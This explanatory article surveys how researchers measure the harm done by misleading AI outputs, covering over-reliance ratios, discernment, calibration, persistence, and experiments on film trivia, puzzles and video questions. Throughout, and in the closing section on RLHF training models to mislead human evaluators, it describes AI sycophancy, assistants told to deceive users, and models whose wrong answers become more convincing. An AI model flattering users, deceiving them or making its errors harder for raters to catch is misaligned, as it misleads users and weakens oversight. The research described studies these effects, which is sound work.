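# How to measure the harm done by misleading AI outputs

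## What misleading output is and which of its effects can be measured

A misleading AI output tends to leave its reader with a false belief, or with more confidence than the evidence warrants. An output can do this without containing a false sentence and without anyone intending it. In ordinary use, the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT produce outputs that invent references, agree with users who are wrong, and overstate how certain the evidence is. Researchers study the effects mostly by experiment. They show people misleading answers and record the results, which may include people's own wrong answers, changed beliefs, misplaced confidence, errors that last for weeks, decisions, and failures to check.

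A misleading output can have one of these effects without the others. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six cases that a language model had made up. The lawyers believed the cases existed, cited them to a judge, and had not looked them up. An experimenter could count the false belief, the filing or the failure to check. A lawyer who at first believed the cases existed but looked them up before filing would do badly on the first measure and well on the other two. Courts have concentrated on the failure to check. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), they have treated fabricated citations as failures of professional verification.

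### Error, flattery, deception and misleading truths

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety, and the claim is false. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show that the same false claim can have several causes, which are hard to tell apart from the wording alone. The model may lack the facts and produce a plausible guess, an honest error that researchers call hallucination. It may have learned that the evidence is mixed or negative but agree with what the user seems to believe because its training rewarded agreement, which is usually called sycophancy. Or it may pursue some objective that a false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged. The effect on a user who buys the supplement is the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Better training signals help with hallucination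 and sycophancy, while a model with a deceptive objective needs constraints on the objective itself.

Researchers disagree about how much misleading output counts as deception. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false, so identifying deception needs evidence of both the model's intention and its beliefs. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) leaves out intention because it is not yet known whether attributing intentions to these systems is useful, but it still distinguishes deception from simple factual error. Shi and colleagues count any output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs. Their definition is the best suited to measuring harm because it depends on the effect on the recipient. However, it also classes an invented footnote as "deception",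 which stretches the ordinary meaning of the word, a problem that the term "misleading" avoids.

Flattery can cause harm without changing what a user believes. A user who already believes in the supplement may believe in it just as much after the chatbot agrees, so questionnaires before and after the conversation would show no change. The user has still missed a correction, and measuring that loss requires a comparison with someone who asked the same question and got an accurate answer.

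True statements can also mislead. For example, an assistant might say that no study has found liver damage from a supplement when nobody has tested for it. Misinformation researchers call this paltering, a term *A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions* (2023) uses for misinformation that isn't literally false. Conversely, *Truth and Deception* (2026), a study of strategic communication, notes that a receiver who knows the sender's bias may correctly understand an untrue statement. Perjury statutes can require a literal falsehood, while consumer protection law recognizes that omission or selective emphasis can mislead.

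To catch these cases, an auditor has to compare the overall impression an answer gives with some record of the facts. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing generative AI, does this. It counts omissions that create a material false impression and cases where a model gives in to a user's repeated pressure without new evidence. It excludes immaterial errors and answers that are merely incomplete.

Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks and found that all of them tested for fabricated content, nine tested for omission, and three touched on true but misleading statements. They explain that omission and misleading truths are harder to test for, because testers must specify what the model should have said or judge what a reader would infer. A model can therefore do well on most factual benchmarks and still mislead people. Experiments on readers often provide the most direct evidence available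 for the subtler kinds of misleading output.

### Harm is a comparison

An output harmed someone if that person would have been better off without it. Experimenters estimate what would have happened without the misleading output by using a control group of people who did not receive it. The treatment effect is the difference in outcome between the people who received the output and the control group, so it depends on what the control group received instead.

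In an invented example, an assistant answers 100 true-or-false questions and gets 80 right. Working alone, users get 60 right, including 12 of the 20 that the assistant gets wrong. With the assistant, they follow 95% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones, and give the opposite answer to the rest. They therefore get 77 right, made up of 76 of the 80 that the assistant gets right and 1 of the 20 that it gets wrong.

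Whether this assistant does harm depends on what it is compared with. The table adds two invented control groups. One uses a flawless assistant and follows it 95% of the time. The other reads the faulty assistant's 100 answers on a printed sheet and follows 80% of them.

| Control group | Its score | Effect of the faulty assistant, all 100 questions | Effect on the 20 questions it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
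| No AI | 60 | +17 | −11 |
| Flawless assistant | 95 | −18 | −18 |
| Same answers on a printed sheet | 68 | +9 | −3 |

Comparing the tool with no AI shows whether a person is better off using it. Comparing it with a flawless assistant isolates the harm done by its errors, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to fix them. Comparing it with a printed sheet of the same answers isolates the effect of the chat format. An experimenter could use this table to reassure or alarm the public, depending on which comparison they chose, and report the results accurately in either case.

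Even "no AI" can refer to several conditions. Blanchard and colleagues found that experimenters compare AI users with people using conventional search, with people using whatever resources they ordinarily would, or, in tests of a warning, with AI users who saw no warning. People with a search engine usually know more than people with nothing, so the same chatbot can look helpful when compared with having nothing but useless when compared with search.

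### Accuracy and over-reliance

Task accuracy is the plainest of the measures: correct final answers divided by all answers. Over-reliance narrows the count to the AI's mistakes.

over-reliance = wrong AI answers accepted ÷ wrong AI answers shown

In the invented example, over-reliance is 95% because users accept 19 of the 20 wrong answers. If a warning that the assistant makes mistakes led users to follow only 70% of its answers, whether right or wrong, over-reliance would fall to 70%. But accuracy would also fall, from 77% to 62%, because users would accept only 56 of the 80 right answers and reject only 6 of the 20 wrong ones. The warning would count as a success if we measured only over-reliance, even though it would leave users barely more accurate than people with no assistant.

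The warning stops users from accepting 5 wrong answers but leads them to reject 20 correct ones. It does more good than harm only if accepting a wrong answer is more than four times as harmful as rejecting a correct one. That may be true for drug doses but is unlikely for trivia. Neither measure weights the two mistakes by their harm, so researchers who report only one measure are, intentionally or not, making an assumption about how much each mistake matters.

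There is also no settled definition of over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing views. Ten studies used what they call the traditional view, which looks only at the AI's answer and the final decision. Ten used an "appropriateness" view, which also asks what the user thought beforehand and ignores cases where user and AI agreed from the start. Two used a "dominance" view, concerned with whether the technology's influence helped or hurt. The same behavior gets different names:

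| User's first answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |

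The top row matters most for harm. A user who was already wrong and stays wrong has accepted a bad answer, but the AI may have changed nothing. For this reason, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses "over-reliance" only for a user who starts out right and changes the answer on wrong advice. Measures of over-reliance also differ in their denominator. One formula that Raees and Papangelis give divides the number of these changed answers by the number of cases in which user and AI first disagreed. The invented users disagree with the assistant on 44 questions. Only the assistant is right on 32 of them, and only the users are right on the other 12. If they follow the assistant 95% of the time in both groups, they change about 11 of their own correct answers to wrong ones, and their over-reliance is 26%, compared with 95% on the traditional count.

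The appropriateness view has two standard ratios, devised by Schemmer and colleagues in 2023 and written out in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024):

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected on right advice ÷ all cases where the user was wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases where the user was right and the AI wrong

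The invented users score 95% and 5%; after the warning they score 70% and 30%. Reporting both ratios makes the trade visible.

Researchers also commonly use simpler counts. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the agreement fraction, which is the share of all decisions that match the AI's, and the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the user switches to the AI's answer. Agreement overstates influence, because some people would have given the AI's answer without seeing it. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, divided by the distance between the two. It runs from 0 for no movement to 1 for full adoption.

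Every measure that depends on a person's first answer requires the experimenter to collect that answer before the AI responds. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that this design fits chatbots. People question a chatbot over many turns, use some paragraphs of its output and discard others, and may not form an opinion until they are in the conversation.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) raises a more basic objection. Teams of people and AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people follow it too little, but the standard count of errors in the same experiments suggests that they follow it too much. The paper therefore defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when the two disagree, and compares it with the probability for a rational decision-maker who has the same information. A person over-relies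 on the AI if their probability is above the rational one and under-relies if it is below.

Suppose users in the invented example can't tell from the questions when the assistant is wrong. A rational user would then follow it in all 44 disagreements, because it is right in 32 of them, and would score 80. By this standard, users who follow it 95% of the time under-rely on it slightly, and the warning makes them under-rely more. If users could instead tell which side was right in every disagreement, the best rate would be 32 out of 44, or 73%, and they would score 92. The warned users follow the assistant at nearly that rate, 70%, but score 62 because they reject answers without regard to which are wrong. Guo and colleagues therefore split the shortfall into a loss from following too much or too little and a loss from following on the wrong occasions.

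Asking people how much they rely on an AI is a poor substitute for measuring what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often participants followed the AI's recommendation, so it accounted for about 18% of the variation in that behavior.

### Telling true from false

The warning in the example made people follow less. It did not make them any better at picking out mistakes. The quantity it failed to improve is discernment, which Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, define as a difference:

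discernment = average belief in true items − average belief in false items

Guay and colleagues argue that studies using only false items cannot distinguish people who spot falsehoods from people who distrust everything. A safeguard that lowers belief in true and false items equally looks effective in such a study but has no effect on discernment. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested in three countries whether interventions also lower belief in true items. Measuring discernment as average belief in true items minus average belief in false ones assumes that believing a truth is worth as much as disbelieving a falsehood. Guay and colleagues accept other weights if researchers fix them before the experiment.

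Signal detection theory, a body of statistics for yes-or-no judgments, separates the two abilities more cleanly. Let H be the share of true items a person accepts (hits) and FA the share of false items the person accepts (false alarms). The function z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.64. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, use the standard formulas:

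sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

threshold: c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(FA)]

Sensitivity is the ability to tell true claims from false ones. The threshold measures general bias, and a higher value means a stronger tendency to reject all claims, true or false. The invented users accept 95% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones, so their sensitivity is zero. The warning lowers both shares to 70%, which raises the threshold from −1.64 to −0.52 but leaves sensitivity at zero. A better safeguard would lower acceptance of wrong answers to 70% and leave acceptance of right answers at 95%. Over-reliance would again be 70%, but accuracy would rise to 82%.

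Data from real people show why the separation matters. Hubeny and colleagues asked 274 Americans to judge 80 political headlines and, in another study, 222 people, most of them British, to judge statements about COVID-19 vaccines. The Americans accepted 28% of the false items and 46% of the true ones, while the second group accepted 24% and 66%. With false items alone, the groups would have looked nearly alike, although the people and materials differed too much for a strict comparison. Among the Americans, a low threshold predicted belief in false headlines more strongly than poor sensitivity did. Their threshold was also lower for headlines that suited their own political side.

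Appropriate reliance on AI, which means following right advice and overriding wrong advice, can also rise without people getting better at telling the two apart. When most advice is right, people can raise their total just by following advice more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on following advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

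Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke argue in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* that the simple difference depends partly on response criteria, meaning how readily people say "true". A calculation supports this. Someone with a sensitivity of 1 and a neutral threshold accepts 69% of true items and 31% of false ones, a difference of 38 points. If the threshold rises to 1 and sensitivity stays the same, the shares fall to 31% and 7%, a difference of 24 points. Discernment appears to have fallen, although the person has only become more cautious. It is safest to report responses to true and false items separately beside any combined score. *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)* also scores general distrust and general gullibility.

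### Belief, confidence and calibration

Recording only whether people accept or reject an answer misses changes in how strongly they believe it. A person who goes from thinking a false claim 60% likely to thinking it 95% likely accepts it both times. Belief shift measures this change as belief after the output minus belief before it, on a scale from 0 to 100, with movement towards the AI's position counted as positive. In a controlled experiment, researchers compare the treatment group's average shift with the control group's.

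Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, measured this shift in 304 people and separately recorded belief switches, in which a person crossed from one side to the other. Participants set a slider, which could not be left at 50, before and after reading an AI response. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone produced the largest changes overall. Highly confident answers also moved beliefs but caused fewer switches, so counting only switches would have understated their influence. Participants quite often moved away from the AI's position, frequently because they had misread it. The average shift can therefore be near zero even when beliefs move a good deal in both directions.

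Confidence needs checking against accuracy. Calibration is the match between the two: of the answers that a person gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. The crudest index is average confidence minus the percentage correct, and a positive figure means overconfidence. The Brier score is finer:

Brier score = average of (stated probability of being right − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

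A perfect score is 0. Someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong gets 1.

Calibration and the Brier score can also disagree. Suppose the invented users, working with the assistant, state 95% confidence in every answer and get 77% right. They are overconfident by 18 points, and their Brier score is 0.21. Working alone, they state 60% confidence and get 60% right, which is perfect calibration but gives a worse Brier score of 0.24. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, and the assistant has improved the users' accuracy enough to outweigh their overconfidence. Someone worried about unwarranted confidence should therefore report the calibration gap too. Guigon, Geay and Charpentier argue in *Rethinking misinformation through plausibility estimation and confidence calibration* that public education should aim for calibrated confidence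 as well as the detection of falsehoods.

### Persistence, later decisions and checking

A false belief that fades by evening does less damage than one that lasts. Persistence is the share of the original effect that survives:

persistence = treatment effect at the later measurement ÷ treatment effect at the first measurement

Researchers also have to measure the control group again at follow-up. If belief in a false claim is at 60 among people who saw a misleading answer and 50 among those who did not, and a month later the figures are 55 and 51, the effect has shrunk from 10 points to 4, a persistence of 40%. If researchers followed only the people who saw the answer, they would find a 5-point drop and could not tell how much of it would have happened anyway. The persistence ratio is unstable when the original effect is small, because a little noise in the denominator can change it a lot.

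Later decisions come closer to what people usually mean by harm. The usual measure is the percentage of the treatment group who buy, sign, donate or take the medicine, minus the percentage of the control group who do. Such decisions are harder to observe than opinions, and researchers often record a proxy outcome instead, such as a stated intention. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring immediately for factual questions but days or weeks later for advice and planning, where consequences take time to appear.

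The verification rate is the share of the AI answers a person receives that they check against another source. Blanchard and colleagues separate attempted from successful verification, since a person may look an answer up and still miss the error. They also distinguish checking from skepticism, the sense that an answer might need checking. People can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or reject it without finding anything wrong. Nearly all the studies Blanchard and colleagues reviewed measured reliance, and few measured the doubt or checking that might have come before it.

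### Outcomes or process

That gap is part of a wider dispute over whether measuring final outcomes is enough. Ibrahim and colleagues want more attention to outcomes because many questions people ask chatbots, about careers or relationships for instance, have no answer key. They would ask whether the user achieved the goal and whether the user's well-being suffered, and they would call it over-reliance when someone relies on the model and does not get the desired result. This extends measurement to cases where accuracy can't be scored, but it also counts bad luck as over-reliance, since a person may check sound advice carefully, follow it and still not get the job. They do recommend tracking behavior, such as clicks on sources, alongside outcomes.

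Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, argue for studying how people work with a chatbot, because the final result cannot separate "active rational reliance" from "passive blind compliance". They logged every click, scroll and keystroke while 77 people used a chatbot to solve a quiz, summarize an article and plan a trip. The researchers had inserted plausible errors into the chatbot's answers. People who let few errors through tended to read the task closely first and to edit what they pasted, while people who let many through copied whole sections and kept returning to the chatbot's text. Some hesitated and asked the chatbot a follow-up question but then accepted the error, so simply counting questions would have made them look cautious.

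The study is a weaker argument against outcome measures than it may appear, because Liu and colleagues used one to decide who had over-relied. They looked for the planted errors in people's finished work, and the behavioral patterns they found matter because they correlate with that measure. Experimenters can detect blind compliance well enough from outcomes when they know the truth and can plant enough mistakes. Process records become more valuable when mistakes are rare. If the invented assistant were right on 99 questions out of 100, a user who accepted everything unread would score 99 and a user who checked every answer and caught the error would score 100, even though logs of their behavior would differ on every question.

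## Accuracy, confidence and "I don't know" on film questions

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, used an assistant that was almost always wrong, which gave them more errors to study than an accurate assistant would. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle that Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Participants could always decline to answer. The share of questions a person declines is called judgment suspension. It separates "I don't know" from a wrong answer, while an accuracy score treats them alike.

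### Why the AI had to be wrong

When an AI is usually right, people who copy its answers instead of saying "I don't know" may be delegating well. Marcoccia and colleagues ruled this out by asking about film details too minor to appear much in online text, so that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, would make up answers. If people then said "I don't know" less often, they would gain almost no correct answers.

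The design can therefore show that deferring to the AI lowered people's scores, but not that they were foolish to defer. Participants did not know that the assistant was unreliable on these questions, and nobody told them afterwards which answers were wrong. Someone whose own chatbot is usually right about films could reasonably have expected this one to be right too.

The experiments also don't show how often ordinary chatbots do this kind of damage. In July 2026 the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the question about Monica's car but were often right on the others. Marcoccia and colleagues say it is untested whether AI advice that is usually correct would reduce people's "I don't know" answers to the same degree.

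### Results study by study

In Study 1a, half the participants could send each question to the live model. The model failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so for Study 1b the researchers stored three of its answers to each question and showed one at random to anyone who asked. Studies 2 to 4 used the same stored answers and added payment for half the participants, who gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. Study 2 also asked people how confident they were after each question. Study 3 dropped the confidence question and reminded paid participants of the stakes with every question. Study 4 displayed the AI's answer automatically.

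| Study | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In Study 2, average confidence among unpaid participants was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. Among paid participants, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5.

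Unpaid participants with AI seem to have copied nearly everything. Two of the 18 stored AI answers contain a response that the study's answer key accepts: green for the turtle in *Momo*, and white for the football shirts, though with the wrong trim. Someone who copied every answer would therefore have scored about 11% at most, and the unpaid groups scored between 7% and 11%.

The lenient answer key accepted "a car" for Monica's vehicle and green, brown or blue for the turtle, so some of the correct answers that people lost by using the AI were probably good guesses rather than memories. The coders also counted blanks and random typing as declining to answer, so a bored participant without AI is scored the same as one who recognized that they didn't know the answer.

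Press coverage combined these studies into one. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reported that willingness to say "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The "I don't know" figures come from Study 1b, the accuracy figures pool the unpaid groups of Studies 2 to 4, and the confidence figures come from Study 2. No group of participants showed all three changes. In Study 2, the only study that measured confidence, the share of questions that participants declined to answer fell from 17% to 1%. The article also reported that payment raised willingness to say "I don't know" from 3% to 8%, but this compares unpaid people in Study 1b with paid people in Study 3. OECD's *AI Advice Reduces Human Judgment and Accuracy, Increases Overconfidence* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents,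 repeats the "I don't know" and accuracy figures and classes the effect as a direct harm.

### What a lost "I don't know" costs

The payments in Studies 2 to 4 let us put all three responses on one scale, but we first need to know whether "correct" is a share of all six questions or only of those a person answered. The paper defines it as each participant's frequency of correct answers, which could mean either. The sample sizes suggest it is a share of all six. If only answered questions counted, anyone who declined all six would have no score and drop out of the analysis. But the analyses of correctness include all 812 people in Study 2, all but one of the 843 in Study 3 and all 853 in Study 4, even though people without AI declined a third or more of the questions in Studies 3 and 4.

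On that reading, paid participants without AI in Study 2 got 33.4% right, declined 21.1% and got the remaining 45.5% wrong:

expected result without AI = (0.334 × 10) − (0.455 × 10) = −1.2 cents per question

expected result with AI = (0.173 × 10) − (0.809 × 10) = −6.4 cents per question

If correctness covered only answered questions, the losses would be about 2.6 and 6.4 cents, so the AI would still be costly.

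The extra loss has two parts. Replacing a correct answer with a wrong one costs 20 cents, and replacing "I don't know" with a wrong answer costs 10. The table shows the net change in each part for paid participants, in cents per question. Small discrepancies are due to rounding.

| Study | Loss, no AI | Loss, with AI | Extra loss from fewer correct answers | Extra loss from fewer "I don't know" answers |
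|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 6.4 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

In Studies 3 and 4, more than half of the extra loss came from people who would otherwise have declined to answer. A researcher who recorded only accuracy would have missed that part.

However, saying "I don't know" less often is harmful only if the AI is wrong often enough. Someone who copies every answer from an AI that is right with probability *p* earns an average of 20*p* − 10 cents per question. They break even if the AI is right half the time and gain 8 cents per question if it is right 90% of the time. With an AI that accurate, the same drop in "I don't know" answers would make people better off on average.

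The payments also raise a doubt about the researchers' suggestion that the collapse occurred because people who see a fluent answer set a lower threshold for how much they need to know before answering. Under these payments, answering makes sense when a person thinks they are more likely right than wrong. Paid participants with AI in Study 2 reported average confidence of 73.5, so answering fitted their beliefs. Those without AI reported 37.7 and still answered 79% of the questions. The AI may instead have raised people's confidence above an unchanged threshold. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare how often people with and without AI decline to answer at the same level of confidence.

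### An assistant that is right half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three experiments that also included correct advice. They call adopting AI answers uncritically "cognitive surrender". Participants solved seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the obvious answer is wrong. They could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation.

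In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without AI got 46% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71% right when it was set to be accurate and 32% when it was set to be faulty. People who consulted it followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, so their over-reliance was 80%. But participants consulted the chatbot on only 53% of the puzzles where it was faulty, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42% of those puzzles.

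Shaw and Nave did not measure how often participants suspended judgment. Accuracy would not change if a faulty AI answer replaced a wrong guess or an "I don't know". The film experiments suggest that faulty answers can replace "I don't know" more often than they replace wrong guesses. Accuracy on the puzzles may therefore understate the harm in settings where people can decline to answer and mistakes have serious consequences.

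### Paying people to be right

Whether payment worked as a safeguard in the film experiments depends on the measure. Paid participants asked the AI for advice on slightly fewer of the six questions: 4.9 instead of 5.4 in Study 2, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3. Among people with AI, payment raised correct answers by 5 to 7 percentage points, which doubled them in Study 4. Nobody in Study 4 could avoid seeing the advice, so the gain there must have come from people overriding it. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether those people looked the answers up elsewhere.

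Payment did much less to restore "I don't know" answers. Among people with AI, it made no detectable difference in Study 2 and raised the rate of these answers to only 8% in Study 3 and 7% in Study 4, compared with around 40% among paid people without AI. Payment was still useful. If we apply the same payoffs to the unpaid groups, it cut the expected loss with AI by 1.5 to 2 cents a question, or roughly a fifth to a quarter.

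The researchers had predicted that AI would blunt the effect of payment on suspension, but they found no sign of this and concluded that payment and AI act largely independently. That conclusion depends on measuring the effect in percentage points. In Study 3, payment raised the rate of declining to answer by similar amounts, 9 points without AI and 6 points with it. In relative terms, the rate rose by about a quarter without AI and more than quadrupled with it, because the rate with AI started close to zero. The data don't show whether the absolute or the relative change matters more.

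There is a further gap. Because nearly all the film advice was wrong, any increase in distrust would have raised people's scores, so the experiments can't show whether payment improved discernment. Shaw and Nave's third experiment can. They gave some of its 450 participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. Among people who consulted the chatbot:

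| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 88% | 80% |
| Payment and feedback | 92% | 58% |

By the signal detection formula, sensitivity rises from about 0.3 to 1.2, while the threshold moves only from −1.0 to −0.8. This means people became better at spotting errors without becoming much more suspicious in general. A good safeguard should produce this pattern, though the calculation is rough because participants chose when to consult the chatbot.

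Payment and feedback look less effective when the harm from faulty advice is measured against working alone. They raised accuracy with the faulty chatbot from 31% to 46%, but they raised accuracy without any AI from 42% to 64%, so the estimated harm grew from 12 points to 19. Each participant answered only one puzzle without AI, so this estimate is too noisy to establish that the harm increased. The results do show that a safeguard can help people who receive bad advice without reducing the harm that advice does.

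Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback, so their experiment can't show which helped. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) varied feedback separately. Participants discussed a series of reasoning questions with language models that argued for assigned answers. With feedback, people followed consistently accurate models 67% of the time and consistently inaccurate ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people did not learn which models to trust.

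When an assistant is usually right, feedback may make people more likely to accept its occasional errors. In the first experiment, the researchers gave some participants an assistant that answered four questions in a row correctly, with feedback each time. When it then argued for a false answer to a question the person had felt unsure about, it succeeded 96% of the time.

### When a question about confidence changes the answer

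Unpaid participants without AI declined to answer 17% of the questions in Study 2, compared with 36% in Study 1a and 44% in Study 1b. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that asking people to rate their confidence had encouraged them to guess. When they removed the rating for Study 3, participants declined 32% of the questions, while the share answered correctly stayed at 28%. If the rating did cause the difference, nearly all the extra guesses it prompted were wrong.

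A researcher who ran only Study 2 would also have missed much of the harm. The AI reduced the share of "I don't know" answers by 16 points in that study, but by 29 to 41 points in the unpaid groups of the other studies. The researcher would have seen the large rise in confidence but concluded that the effect on "I don't know" answers was modest.

The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best, because the researchers compared separate experiments with different participants. Psychologists use the term "reactivity" for changes in behavior caused by measuring it, and their findings on confidence ratings are mixed. *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?* (Double and Birney, 2019) found that the ratings had no overall effect on people's scores on pattern puzzles. But people who had predicted high scores for themselves did better when asked how confident they were. They also did better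 when asked how confident they were that two squares matched in color, which suggests that the word "confident" was responsible. Double and Birney's review, *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (2019), cites a study in which confidence ratings had no effect on performance on general knowledge questions, the closest case to film trivia. However, these studies measured performance, not willingness to decline to answer. A film experiment that randomly assigned half the participants to rate their confidence would test the explanation directly.

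### Confidence and accuracy can move separately

In the film experiments, confidence rose as accuracy fell. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, both rose because half the advice was good. People with the chatbot reported 77% confidence and got about 51% of the puzzles right overall, compared with 65% confidence and 46% right for people without it. Overconfidence was therefore about 20 points without the chatbot and 26 with it. Participants rated their confidence only once, at the end, so we can't tell whether they were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence in each answer, and it was about the same whether the chatbot was accurate or faulty.

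Confidence can also rise when accuracy hardly changes. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, average confidence on the last question rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% after it, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. Some of that rise may have happened anyway, because the researchers had picked a question on which each person's confidence was unusually low.

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) describes an experiment that randomly assigned people to receive AI advice or no advice. It linked increases in confidence to seeing the advice, not to relying on it. If that holds more widely, counting how many wrong answers people accept would miss some of the unwarranted confidence that AI produces.

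The opposite pattern appeared when people searched videos for facts. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) asked 917 people questions about the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. Everyone could watch short news clips containing the answers, and some could also ask an AI assistant that had processed the clips. For one group, the assistant was helpful for two rounds, then gave plausible false answers in the third.

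Among people who had not watched the relevant part of a video, the helpful assistant raised accuracy by 27 to 35 percentage points compared with having no AI. The deceiving assistant lowered it by 29 to 32 points, to around 20%. Among people who had watched the relevant part, the deceiving assistant lowered accuracy by only 5 to 9 points. Separating the results this way probably understates the harm, because having an assistant also led people to skip the videos. People without AI gave about a quarter of their answers without watching the relevant part, compared with 45% for short videos and 60% for longer ones in the deceptive round.

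In the video task, average confidence stayed near 4.5 out of 5 whether people had no AI, the helpful assistant or the deceiving one, so the deception barely changed confidence. But people who skipped the video were nearly as confident as everyone else and got about four in five answers wrong, so their confidence was very poorly calibrated. Confidence on the film questions started low, which left room for a large rise. In the video task, people were already confident without AI, and the deceiving assistant did harm by making that confidence unwarranted.

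## Evaluators and novices who accept incorrect work

In the film and video experiments, people saw wrong answers because researchers chose questions the model couldn't answer or told an assistant to deceive. Training can also make a model's errors more convincing without anyone intending it. Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings, and adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. This process rewards correct answers as long as raters can tell them from wrong ones. Otherwise, a wrong answer that looks right is rated just as highly, and training favors anything that makes errors harder to spot, such as an invented quotation that a hurried rater won't look up.

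### Better at convincing, no better at the task

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report what they call the first systematic study of this effect. They compared how people judged the work of two small open models before and after RLHF.

One model answered questions about passages that averaged 5,000 tokens (word fragments), choosing between two answers and writing an argument for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes with the passage and the argument to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote Python programs to solve algorithm problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases.

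For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. Their evaluators checked programs in a similar way.

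| | Questions, specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

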